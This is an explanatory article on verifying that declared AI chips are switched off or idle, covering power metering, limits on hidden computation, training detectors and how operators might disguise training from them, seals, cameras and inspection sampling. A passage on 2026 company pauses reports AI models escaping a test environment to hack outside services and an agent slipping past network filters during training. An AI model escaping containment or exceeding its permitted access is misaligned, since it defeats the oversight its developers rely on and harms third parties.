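# How to verify that declared AI chips are switched off or idle, using power data, on-site generation records and thermal imaging

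## What it means for AI chips to be idle, and why an agreement would require proof

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. H100s need so much power and cooling that their owners run them in data centres, which are buildings that supply racks of servers with electricity, cooling and network connections. Companies train their most capable models on thousands of these chips at once. Anyone who wants to slow AI development can therefore focus on the chips, because they are expensive, only a few firms can make them, and they do nothing without electricity.

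Researchers have proposed agreements under which states would pause or limit AI development, which may require certain chips to stop computing for a time. States that distrust each other would want verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Much of the evidence that chips are switched off lies outside them, in the electricity that reaches the site, the fuel its generators burn and the heat that leaves the building.

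### The operator, the verifier and the declaration

The operator is the company or state that runs the chips. The verifier is the outside party, perhaps an international inspectorate or a team from a rival state, that checks the operator's statements. The check starts with a declaration, in which the operator reports the number, type and location of its chips and states that they are idle.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out what such a declaration could contain. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans, and it includes a full draft treaty to that end. Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (16 H100-equivalents). Within 120 days, each state must register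 the location, type and quantity of the chips in these clusters, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an operator cannot shrink the declared stock by writing chips off.

A declaration that chips are switched off or idle covers only the chips the operator admits to having, but it gives the verifier a definite claim to test about those chips.

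Proof that chips declared idle really are idle would help catch cheating and help get states to agree in the first place. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. They want a violation to very probably trigger a warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare compute governance to taxation, in which a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for what was missed. They argue that enforcement without audits invites secret evasion.

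### Powered off, powered idle and working

An operator could honestly call a chip "idle" in two different conditions. A chip that is powered off receives no electricity and cannot compute. A chip that is powered idle draws some electricity but runs no work, and because its server is on, the operator can send it a job at any moment. A working chip is running a job, such as training a new model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather.

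The difference between powered off and powered idle matters to the verifier because it determines how much current the chips may draw. Software on a server can report that a chip is idle, but the operator controls that software. The verifier would rather rely on an off-chip sensor, a measuring device separate from the chip and its software, such as a meter on a supply cable. If the operator has promised that the chips are powered off, the cable that feeds them should carry no current, and the operator would have to explain any sustained reading. If the operator has promised only that they are powered idle, some current is legitimate, and the verifier has to judge whether it is small enough to rule out work. That judgement depends on the server model, its settings and how many servers share the cable. If an agreement uses the word "idle" without defining it, the parties will have to settle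 later which condition applies.

### How electricity reaches a chip

Most data centres take their electricity from the public grid. It arrives at high voltage, typically tens of thousands of volts, and a transformer steps it down. It then feeds an uninterruptible power supply, as *A Complete Model for Modular Simulation of Data Centre Power Load* (2018) describes. This is a bank of batteries with control electronics that takes over at once if the grid fails. Distribution units then split the supply among the rows of racks. A power supply inside each server converts the alternating current to low-voltage direct current, and regulators on the circuit board lower this to the roughly one volt that the chip uses.

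The batteries can power the site only for the short time that backup generators need to start. Most of these generators burn diesel, and operators size them to run at least the vital servers for a reasonable period. They usually connect between the transformer and the batteries, at a switch that selects either grid or generator power. Turbines, fuel cells or solar panels that supply a site every day also commonly connect at its main switchgear, on the site's side of the grid meter. From the connection point onward, current from any of these sources reaches the chips through the same equipment as grid power.

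A meter at the grid connection can read zero while diesel generators keep every server running. A meter between the batteries and the distribution units would measure the current whatever its source, but the verifier needs access to the building to install one.

The power that servers, storage and network equipment draw is the IT load. Everything else, such as cooling, lighting and security, makes up the house load. Cooling is usually the biggest consumer after the servers, and it may get its power by a separate route. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) describes a typical layout in which the motors of the chillers and cooling-tower fans connect directly to the grid. A site whose chips are all powered off will still draw some power, at least for lights, alarms and the cooling of whatever else is in the building. The verifier should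 therefore expect a low reading at the site boundary and needs to know in advance roughly how low.

### The proposal for an emergency shutdown

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a long survey of verification methods by two MIRI researchers, describes using the power supply to prove a shutdown. One problem it covers is how to show that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. Most of the methods it lists for this involve finding out what the chips are doing. The "emergency chip shutdown" entry removes that need by disconnecting the data centre from its primary and backup power supplies, since chips without the power to operate cannot be training anything.

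Scher and Thiergart think an outsider could probably confirm that chips are switched off or idle without intrusive inspection. They suggest using the data centre's power draw, knowledge of on-site generation and potentially thermal imaging, which uses infrared radiation to show how warm surfaces are. The verifier needs to know about on-site generation because it could be powering the servers even when the draw from the grid is low. Large sites use a lot of power, which makes it easier to tell whether their chips are running. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. The estimate is based on Nvidia's data sheet for the server, so cooling would add to it.

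Scher and Thiergart rate the shutdown's feasibility as "High" and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and put in place. "High" means that they know of no major technological hurdle, though some details may be fiddly. The estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and their ratings quick, preliminary estimates in which they mostly have low confidence. The technical part of the rating is easy to believe, since electricians routinely cut power to buildings and meters are old technology. But the rating also assumes that a state would let foreigners watch the shutdown.

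Scher and Thiergart's entry is a few sentences long and does not specify how accurate the meters must be, who should own them, or how much leftover power would count as a violation. They also describe a narrower version, in which the operator unplugs only the AI chips and the verifier relies on cameras or inspections. Cutting power to a whole site would also stop any important non-AI computing there, so they stress that AI chips should not be housed alongside other computers.

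### Shutdown as the fallback in a draft treaty

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let operators keep running existing AI services under supervision, rather than switch off every AI chip. Article VII lists the tools for that supervision, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, off-chip measurements of power and heat, and repeat runs of declared work. Under its third paragraph, if the treaty's technical body judges that it cannot get sufficient assurance about what some hardware is doing, the operator must power that hardware off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must continually verify that it stays off.

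A great many chips could be subject to shutdown at first. Scher and colleagues expect that current chips contain security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring. Until better technology matures, they write, chips will probably have to be either monitored continuously on site or shut off. They estimate that robust monitoring hardware is two to five years away, so a shutdown under Article VII might last much longer than the word "emergency" implies.

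The word "continually" carries a good deal of weight, as the treaty's own numbers make clear. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers AI models use. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their theoretical speed, would need about two years to get there. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would need under three hours:

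10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip) = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

A real run would take longer, because it is hard to coordinate so many chips efficiently and a cold site takes time to restart. A verifier who visited such a site once a month and had no instruments there between visits would still prove very little.

The two MIRI documents emphasise different means of proof. The 2024 survey suggests that evidence from outside the building would probably be sufficient. The 2025 draft lists in-person inspectors first, and its commentary says that power draw and heat at the perimeter can give "some clues" about what a data centre is doing. That remark covers all data centres, including busy ones, which are harder to verify, but it is still a reason not to assume that utility bills and thermal images would satisfy a suspicious government.

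No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft does have supporters. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists it as one of two models for an international deal to slow AI development.

### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies paused particular kinds of training, but their other computing continued, so the pauses were not trial runs for a shutdown.

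OpenAI paused AI training twice. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then halted some training for two weeks, while work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with software tools. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家. ChatGPT and the company's paid interface for developers ran as normal throughout, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

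Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, "by at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

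Neither company declared any chips idle. The chips that would have trained the paused models may have sat powered on but idle, or they may have gone straight to other work. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July breach, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to run AI agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. A meter on the supply cable would have recorded that safety work like any other load.

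The public evidence comes from the companies themselves. IANS and 北京商报 both relied on OpenAI's own report, and neither mentions an outside inspector, though an unpublicised check is possible. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. But it concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The independent evaluator METR was also inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but the work Tech Trenches describes was measuring how fast the company's AI was improving. Amodei proposes that the law should place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

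Power data could not have filled the gap. If a verifier had metered every Anthropic data centre in December, the readings would have shown busy sites whether the company had kept its promise or quietly begun pretraining early. To tell the difference, the verifier would have had to know what the chips were computing.

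## Why it is easier to show that chips are idle than to show what they compute

A meter on a busy data centre records how much electricity the chips use. The verifier has to infer from this what the chips are computing, and a dishonest operator can arrange the work to mislead. If the operator has declared the chips idle, the verifier only has to check that they draw little or no power.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to use measurements such as power to tell what kind of work chips were doing if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the verifier. Researchers have since quantified this difficulty.

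### One power reading fits many workloads

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter. They describe the power that a chip draws with a simple model:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

In symbols, P = rF + P₀. The overhead, P₀, is the power the chip draws even when it computes nothing, such as the power lost to current leaking through its transistors. It is separate from the site's house load.

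The energy a chip uses per operation depends on choices that the operator controls and that a meter outside the chip does not record, so the verifier cannot calculate the amount of work by subtracting the overhead and dividing by a fixed energy per operation. Much of the energy goes into switching transistors, so an operation uses less when the numbers are short or barely change from one step to the next. On an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the values of the numbers by a factor of almost 2, and their place in memory by about 4%. The operation that used the most energy took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the one that used the least took 0.786.

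A chip that performs a few energy-intensive operations can therefore draw the same power as a chip that performs many that use less energy each. A better meter would not remove this ambiguity, which remained even when the researchers assumed a perfect one.

### How much work a power trace can hide

Kimpson and colleagues express the ambiguity as β (beta). It is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the power trace, divided by the amount the chip could do in the same period at full speed in its declared number format. If β is 0.5, hidden work equal to half the chip's full-speed output could go unnoticed. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than declared work. For example, an A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second in fp16, a 16-bit format common in training, but up to 624 trillion in int8, an 8-bit format.

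To derive β, the researchers assume that some other check has confirmed that the declared work really ran, in its declared format. The verifier calculates the most energy that an honest operator could have used for that work and raises an alarm only if the meter shows more. A cheating operator would do the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the energy saved on hidden work. The energy limit on hidden work is then

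β(energy) = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F_max)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. ΔP₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead power, and F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up a share h of the period, so hidden work cannot exceed (1 − h) × γ, where γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. If the hidden work uses int8 and the declared work uses fp16, γ is 2. β is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit.

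On the A100, a declared fp16 operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, the least energy-intensive hidden operation used 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead varied over a range of 41.2 watts. With these inputs, β reaches its worst value, 1.16, when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. A verifier with only a power meter and knowledge of the declared format could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's entire declared capacity.

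The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it is calculated with every uncertain quantity set to the value that most helps the cheater, and perhaps no real program could achieve that combination. So Kimpson and colleagues also built and ran a cheating schedule, which stayed under the alarm limit while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

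The verifier can lower β with more information or stronger assumptions. Re-running the declared work on trusted chips to measure its energy use would lower β to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knows how fast the operator's chips were clocked. Without that information β stays near 1, and no method for obtaining it is ready to deploy. If the verifier also assumes that the hidden work resembles the parts of a real language model that the researchers measured, β falls to 0.071. A narrower range for the overhead lowers it to 0.059, but this figure requires all of these conditions to hold. All the figures come from a single model of chip, whose energy use the researchers read from the chip's own counter. They offer no version of the formula for a whole site.

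### The idle case

Kimpson and colleagues remark that an idle machine has plenty of free capacity but almost no cover for hidden work. They do not quantify this, so the calculation that follows is not theirs, though it uses their formula and measurements.

If the operator declares no work, h is zero. The first term of the energy limit vanishes, and with it all the uncertainty about what a declared operation costs. Only the uncertainty about overhead remains:

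β(0) = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² J × 312 × 10¹² per second) ≈ 0.26

The time limit no longer helps the verifier. The whole period is available for hidden work, which could reach twice the chip's declared capacity before time ran out. Detection therefore depends on how precisely the verifier knows how much power an idle chip should draw.

β is 0.26, less than a quarter of the worst case for a working chip, and the verifier can establish this without re-running anything or finding out the clock speed. But a β of 0.26 still means that about a quarter of each chip's capacity could be in use without being noticed.

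Both inputs to the calculation favour the cheater, so a real verifier could probably do better. The researchers measured the overhead in five idle conditions. The lowest reading, 62.9 watts, came from a cold chip that no program had yet opened. The highest, 96.2 watts, came immediately after a heavy job, and within five readings the draw had fallen to 76.5 watts. They widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error. A chip that has been idle for weeks should not draw as much power as one that has just finished a heavy job, so the verifier could set the upper limit lower.

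The cost of 0.51 picojoules is also generous, because it is the cost of multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. In the language-model tests, a hidden operation cost at least 2.53 picojoules. And if a trusted instrument on the site reported the overhead directly, only the meter's own error would remain, which Kimpson and colleagues put at about 8.5 watts. The idle case then works out as follows:

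| Uncertainty about idle draw, per chip | Cheapest hidden operation | β with no declared work |
|---|---|---|
| 41.2 W (full measured range) | 0.51 pJ (multiplying zeros) | 0.26 |
| 41.2 W | 2.53 pJ (language-model work) | 0.05 |
| 8.5 W (overhead reported directly) | 0.51 pJ | 0.05 |
| 8.5 W | 2.53 pJ | 0.01 |

Even 0.05 allows a lot of computation on a large site. On 100,000 A100s, 41.2 watts per chip would power about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ language-model operations per second. At that rate, the chips would take about a week to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the MIRI draft treaty prohibits training. A real operator would take much longer, because the calculation assumes perfect efficiency and mostly 8-bit arithmetic, which Kimpson and colleagues do not think is a viable way to pretrain a frontier model. Still, a verifier who accepted "powered idle" for several months based on energy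 totals alone would leave room for a sizeable amount of undetected computation.

Cutting power to the chips closes most of that gap, because an honest operator's chips then have no overhead either. The lowest reading from the A100 was about 60 watts, even after allowing for meter error, so a chip has to draw roughly that much before it can compute at all. The verifier can then look for any power draw, rather than for a small excess above an uncertain idle draw.

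If a cable feeds 1,000 A100s that are switched on but idle, their power draw could fall anywhere within a range about 41 kilowatts wide. If the chips are declared off and the meter could miss at most 1 kilowatt, no more than 16 could be switched on at all without being detected. The verifier still has to check whether electricity could reach the chips by another route. Inspectors can do that by examining wiring, generators and batteries, without knowing anything about AI.

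### Telling training from permitted work

Many proposed agreements would let operators keep some chips running. They would typically permit inference, in which a finished model answers users' requests, and restrict training. A verifier checking such a rule with a power meter has to tell inference from training.

Training does leave traces. After a model processes a batch of data in the forward pass, the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that this backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and that inference does not need it. The chips then update the parameters, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so power dips briefly.

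Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for these traces by clamping a current probe around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. They sampled the current ten million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 openly available language models and 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. A classifier first separated AI work from everything else and then separated training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

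Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 more traces in which they disguised training as inference in four ways, as a dishonest operator might. They trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the hardest. An extra rule based on the brief dip during updates raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%. These are good results for the verifier, but they come from one chip and four disguises, and a determined state would try others.

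Rahman and Tajdari instead read nine of the chip's built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs. They then went through five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% against unfamiliar disguises that exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked.

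The classifier also mistook about 3% of permitted work for training. If that rate held on a site with 100,000 chips, all doing permitted work, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. A verifier could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold, but would then miss more real training.

The counters have a more basic problem, because software under the operator's control reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if special hardware protects the readings from tampering. Kimpson and colleagues note that such protection does not yet exist. An off-chip sensor avoids this problem, but putting a probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment inside someone else's data centre.

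A meter at the edge of the site would be far less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested such a meter in simulation. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw of the whole site rises and falls in rhythm. The paper's program follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. Within five minutes it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

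Of the eight simulated disguises, only one type seriously weakened the detector. Its most effective form hid 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, but nearly all the rest would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

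The study's main weakness is its synthetic data. The researchers took the training pattern from published measurements, but they designed the inference pattern themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The detector also responds to a rhythm in power use that is not unique to training, since large batches of inference and a chip's own power controls can produce a similar cycle. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out this rhythm, though the verifier could add a second meter between the battery and the chips.

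An operator disguises forbidden work by making it look like permitted work. When no work is permitted, the operator can only imitate the low power draw of an idle chip, and any useful amount of computing raises the draw. Smoothing the power curve with a battery does not help much, because an idleness check measures total energy rather than patterns, and the site must still import or generate the energy for weeks of computing.

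### What the verifier does not need to see

The checks also differ in what the operator has to reveal. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that the declared uses of the chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. To confirm the declared uses of working chips, the verifier must establish which models, data and code the operator ran, so that it can test them. One of their methods is to re-run part of the declared work on a separate group of computers that both sides trust, and to use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

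Companies and governments guard models, data and code closely because a rival who copied them could save years of work. Baker and colleagues therefore want the analysis done in secure facilities that keep this material confidential. They list the trusted computers among the things still to be built, and they expect that states could evade the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

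The first of Baker and colleagues' tasks does not apply to idle chips, because the operator has declared no work and there is no program to re-run, model to test or training data to inspect. The verifier needs to know how many chips there are, where their power comes from and how much they use.

The advantage is smaller over the training detectors, which do not read models or data either. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their counters record only physical effects, such as heat and power. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used such signals to reconstruct a model's structure, its parameters and even the text that users had typed. An operator might well object to a probe that samples the current of a working chip ten million times a second. The same probe would pick up nothing from a chip that is powered off, and a slow meter would show that the chip is off just as well.

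An idleness check would reveal some secrets, because the verifier would learn how the site is wired, how much power it can take and what else it runs. A commercial operator would probably accept this, but a military one might not, particularly if the inspectors came from a rival state.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Other researchers, like the drafters of the MIRI treaty, treat a shutdown as the fallback. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes it as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring of working chips. These states could power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but they would lose the income from inference. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that a complete shutdown of the facility would be reliable even if powering off particular hardware left some doubt, because the operator can cut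 power to all the chips from a single point.

Koopmanschap and Barten did not test this, and they set aside legal and political obstacles. But the physics supports their claim if seals, cameras or inspectors can show that the power stays cut.

The case is weaker for chips that are powered on but idle. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found that an idle chip's current varied more from day to day than that of a chip generating text, so a verifier who had recorded an idle chip once could not assume that its current would look the same a week later. The meter's position also matters. According to Kimpson and colleagues, an A100 draws about 370 watts at full load and at most about 100 when idle, so a meter on a single chip would immediately show a burst of work.

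A meter on a cable shared by many chips might not reveal that some of them are running. If the cable feeds 1,000 A100s, about 130 could run at full load while the others idled at their lowest draw, and the total would be no higher than 1,000 idle chips might draw. The verifier could narrow this margin by metering smaller groups of chips or by requiring the operator to keep idle chips in one specified state, but requiring the chips to be powered off would be simpler.

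Mixed sites bring back uncertainty about how much power the permitted work uses, which the idle declaration had removed. Suppose the agreement lets an A100 spend a tenth of its capacity on permitted work. By the formula of Kimpson and colleagues, uncertainty about that work's power use adds about 34 watts to the 41 watts of uncertainty about overhead. This raises β from 0.26 to 0.47, nearly doubling the room for hidden work.

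The calculation is harder for a whole site because the operator can choose how to spread the permitted work across the chips, and Kimpson and colleagues do not resolve that case. A rhythm detector would also be less reliable if the agreement allowed small training runs, since these have rhythms of their own. On a mixed site, the verifier should therefore ask for the idle chips to have their own supply cable. The operator can then disconnect that cable, and the verifier can meter it, while the permitted work continues elsewhere in the building.

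## Taking the chips out of use and keeping them out

Before the operator cuts any power, the verifier needs to know that the declared chips are in the building. A dummy server draws no current and gives off no heat, so it would pass every idleness test while the real chips ran somewhere else.

### Counting and identifying the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could confirm that exported American chips are where they should be. Before a visit, the operator gives the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of arriving shipments. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with these records.

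All of those documents come from the operator, so the verifier also needs a chip count from another source. Scher and colleagues propose building one from chip makers' and distributors' sales records for the previous few years, with international inspectors spot-checking the data.

A plain serial number is weak evidence because it is just a printed label or text that software reports, and the operator can change either. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. A 2026 criminal case suggests that the deception may take little effort. American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), the prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped the real servers and then staged thousands of physical replicas in a warehouse. Surveillance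 cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and an accomplice loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. The same dummies allegedly later fooled a US Commerce Department audit.

One defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, according to the indictment that Avellar and Grunewald summarise. They advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who shows them round, examine labels for tampering and test that the equipment works.

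The verifier cannot test whether a chip works once it is powered off, so this test should happen before the shutdown begins. Many AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key and can use it to sign a message, which is better proof of identity than a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and these signatures as confirmation. The inspectors could collect the signatures while the servers are still running and seal the racks immediately afterwards. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether a state could extract the keys from current chips, so some physical examination is still worthwhile.

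Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The verifier names a chip by its serial number, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby embassy or consulate for examination. They expect the burden to be small even at a working site, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. At an idle site, the operator would lose no computing time.

### Five ways to take a chip out of use

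Once the verifier trusts the inventory, the operator can take the chips out of use in five ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. Its times are rough estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s.

| Step | What it proves | Time to reverse | Risk to equipment | What the verifier must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the jobs, leave the servers on | Little, since work can resume on command | Seconds to minutes | Almost none | Continuous power readings |
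| Shut the servers down | The chips are off at the moment of the check | Minutes, by remote command | Low, though some parts may fail on restart | Continuous power readings, close to zero |
| Open and lock the breakers | No current can reach the racks through those breakers | Minutes for one row, hours for the site | Low after an orderly shutdown | Sealed breakers, dead cables and a full wiring plan |
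| Unplug the racks | The racks have no supply, whatever position the breakers are in | Minutes for one rack, a day or more for the site | Low, mainly worn connectors | Loose, sealed cable ends |
| Move the chips to storage | The chips cannot run until someone reinstalls them | Hours for one server, weeks for the site | Highest, from knocks, static and coolant leaks | A full count in a sealed room |

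If the operator only stops the jobs, the chips stay powered but idle, and inspectors have nothing to seal. Shutting down the servers is better, but most contain a small controller that stays on so that administrators can start the machine over the network. The supply cable therefore still carries a little current, and the operator can restart the whole hall without sending anyone in.

Opening the breakers puts a physical gap in the circuit. Electricians already lock breakers open with padlocks while they work on the wiring beyond them, and the verifier could add its own seal to the padlock. Data centres commonly feed each rack from two separate supplies in case one fails, so the inspectors have to find and seal the breakers on both. They should check the wiring plan against the actual cables and use a voltage tester to confirm that the rack side is dead. In liquid-cooled racks, coolant that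 stands still for months can corrode the pipes or grow bacteria, so the operator may ask to keep the pumps running, which adds to the house load.

Unplugging the racks makes inspectors less dependent on the wiring plan, because the break in the power connection is at the rack itself and visible on camera.

Storage takes the longest to reverse. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 100,000 of them fill 12,500 servers. If 50 crews each reinstalled one server an hour, the work would take 250 hours, or about a month of eight-hour days. But servers on pallets are much easier to carry away than servers bolted into racks. For a shutdown of weeks or months, sealed breakers seem more sensible, because they disturb the equipment least and leave a trace if the operator closes them. Storage makes more sense for chips that will stay idle for years.

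Restart times for a whole site can also overstate how long cheating would take, since an operator could cheat on a small scale by restarting only a few racks.

### Seals, cameras and exits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspectors could visit data centres today without any new technology, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.

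A tamper-evident seal on a breaker is meant to show whether someone has removed it. It does not physically prevent anyone from closing the breaker, since wire cutters will remove it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear inspectorate, has long used metal seals made of a wire loop whose ends lock inside a small metal cap. Each cap has unique marks on its inner surface. Inspectors record the marks before they attach the seal and compare them when they take it off, to check that the operator has not replaced it.

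At an idle data centre, inspectors could seal breaker handles, rack doors, loose plugs and storage-room doors. A seal on a breaker won't show whether someone has run a new cable around the breaker, so the verifier also needs cameras on the switchgear and the aisles. Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would want to install their own cameras rather than rely on the operator's.

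Camera footage of an idle site hardly changes from one day to the next, so an old recording would look much like a live one. Avellar and Grunewald, who also worry about AI-generated video, suggest several safeguards. Each camera can hold a cryptographic certificate that shows which device produced the footage, and each can stand in view of another camera that would record any interference. During a live session, the verifier can ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as hold up a code. Nuclear inspectors also have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheat would have to deceive both at once.

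The exits need monitoring too, because chips taken out of the building can be used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart point to the START treaty on long-range American and Soviet nuclear weapons, which provided for continuous monitoring at the gates of certain plants. They think data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, and that setting this up would take less than two years. Monitoring should be easier at an idle site than at a working one, because few deliveries need to arrive or leave and guards can open every crate large enough to hold a server.

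### How many racks to check

Inspectors at a large site cannot examine every rack on every visit, but random checks can still make cheating risky. Suppose k of the site's N racks are running when they should be off. One random check misses them with probability 1 − k/N. The chance that n random checks find at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 100 of a site's 1,000 racks are running and inspectors check 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one running rack is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 10 are running, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and the inspectors would need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

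The formula slightly understates the inspectors' chances because it allows them to pick the same rack twice. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which applies similar arithmetic to the search for nuclear warheads on satellites, compares sampling without repeats to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If inspectors never repeat a rack, about 260 checks are enough for a 95% chance. The paper also accounts for inspectors who look at the right object but fail to recognise it. If they recognise a violation only 80% of the time, the 96% in the first case falls to about 92%.

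Ten racks with 32 H100s each hold 320 chips. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty's calculation, those chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 36 days. A hundred racks would reach it in less than four days, so that violation could begin and end between two monthly visits.

Seals largely solve this problem because they stay broken after someone opens a rack. If inspectors check seals rather than look for running servers, k includes every rack that anyone has opened since the last visit, even if it is off again by the time they arrive. Surprise also matters less with seals, because an operator with an hour's notice can shut down a server but cannot repair a unique seal.

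More frequent checks also help. Inspectors who live near the site and check ten random racks a day would make 360 checks in 36 days, which gives them a 97% chance of finding at least one of ten running racks. If a single visit has a 26% chance of discovery, three visits raise it to about 60%. Even modest odds may deter a state that would lose a great deal if caught. All these figures assume that the inspectors choose at random and that the operator cannot predict or obstruct the choice.

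### The freezes at Yongbyon

Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as or less than the inspections states already accept under nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The closest precedent for checking that chips are idle is at Yongbyon in North Korea, where the IAEA twice verified that known nuclear plants stayed shut.

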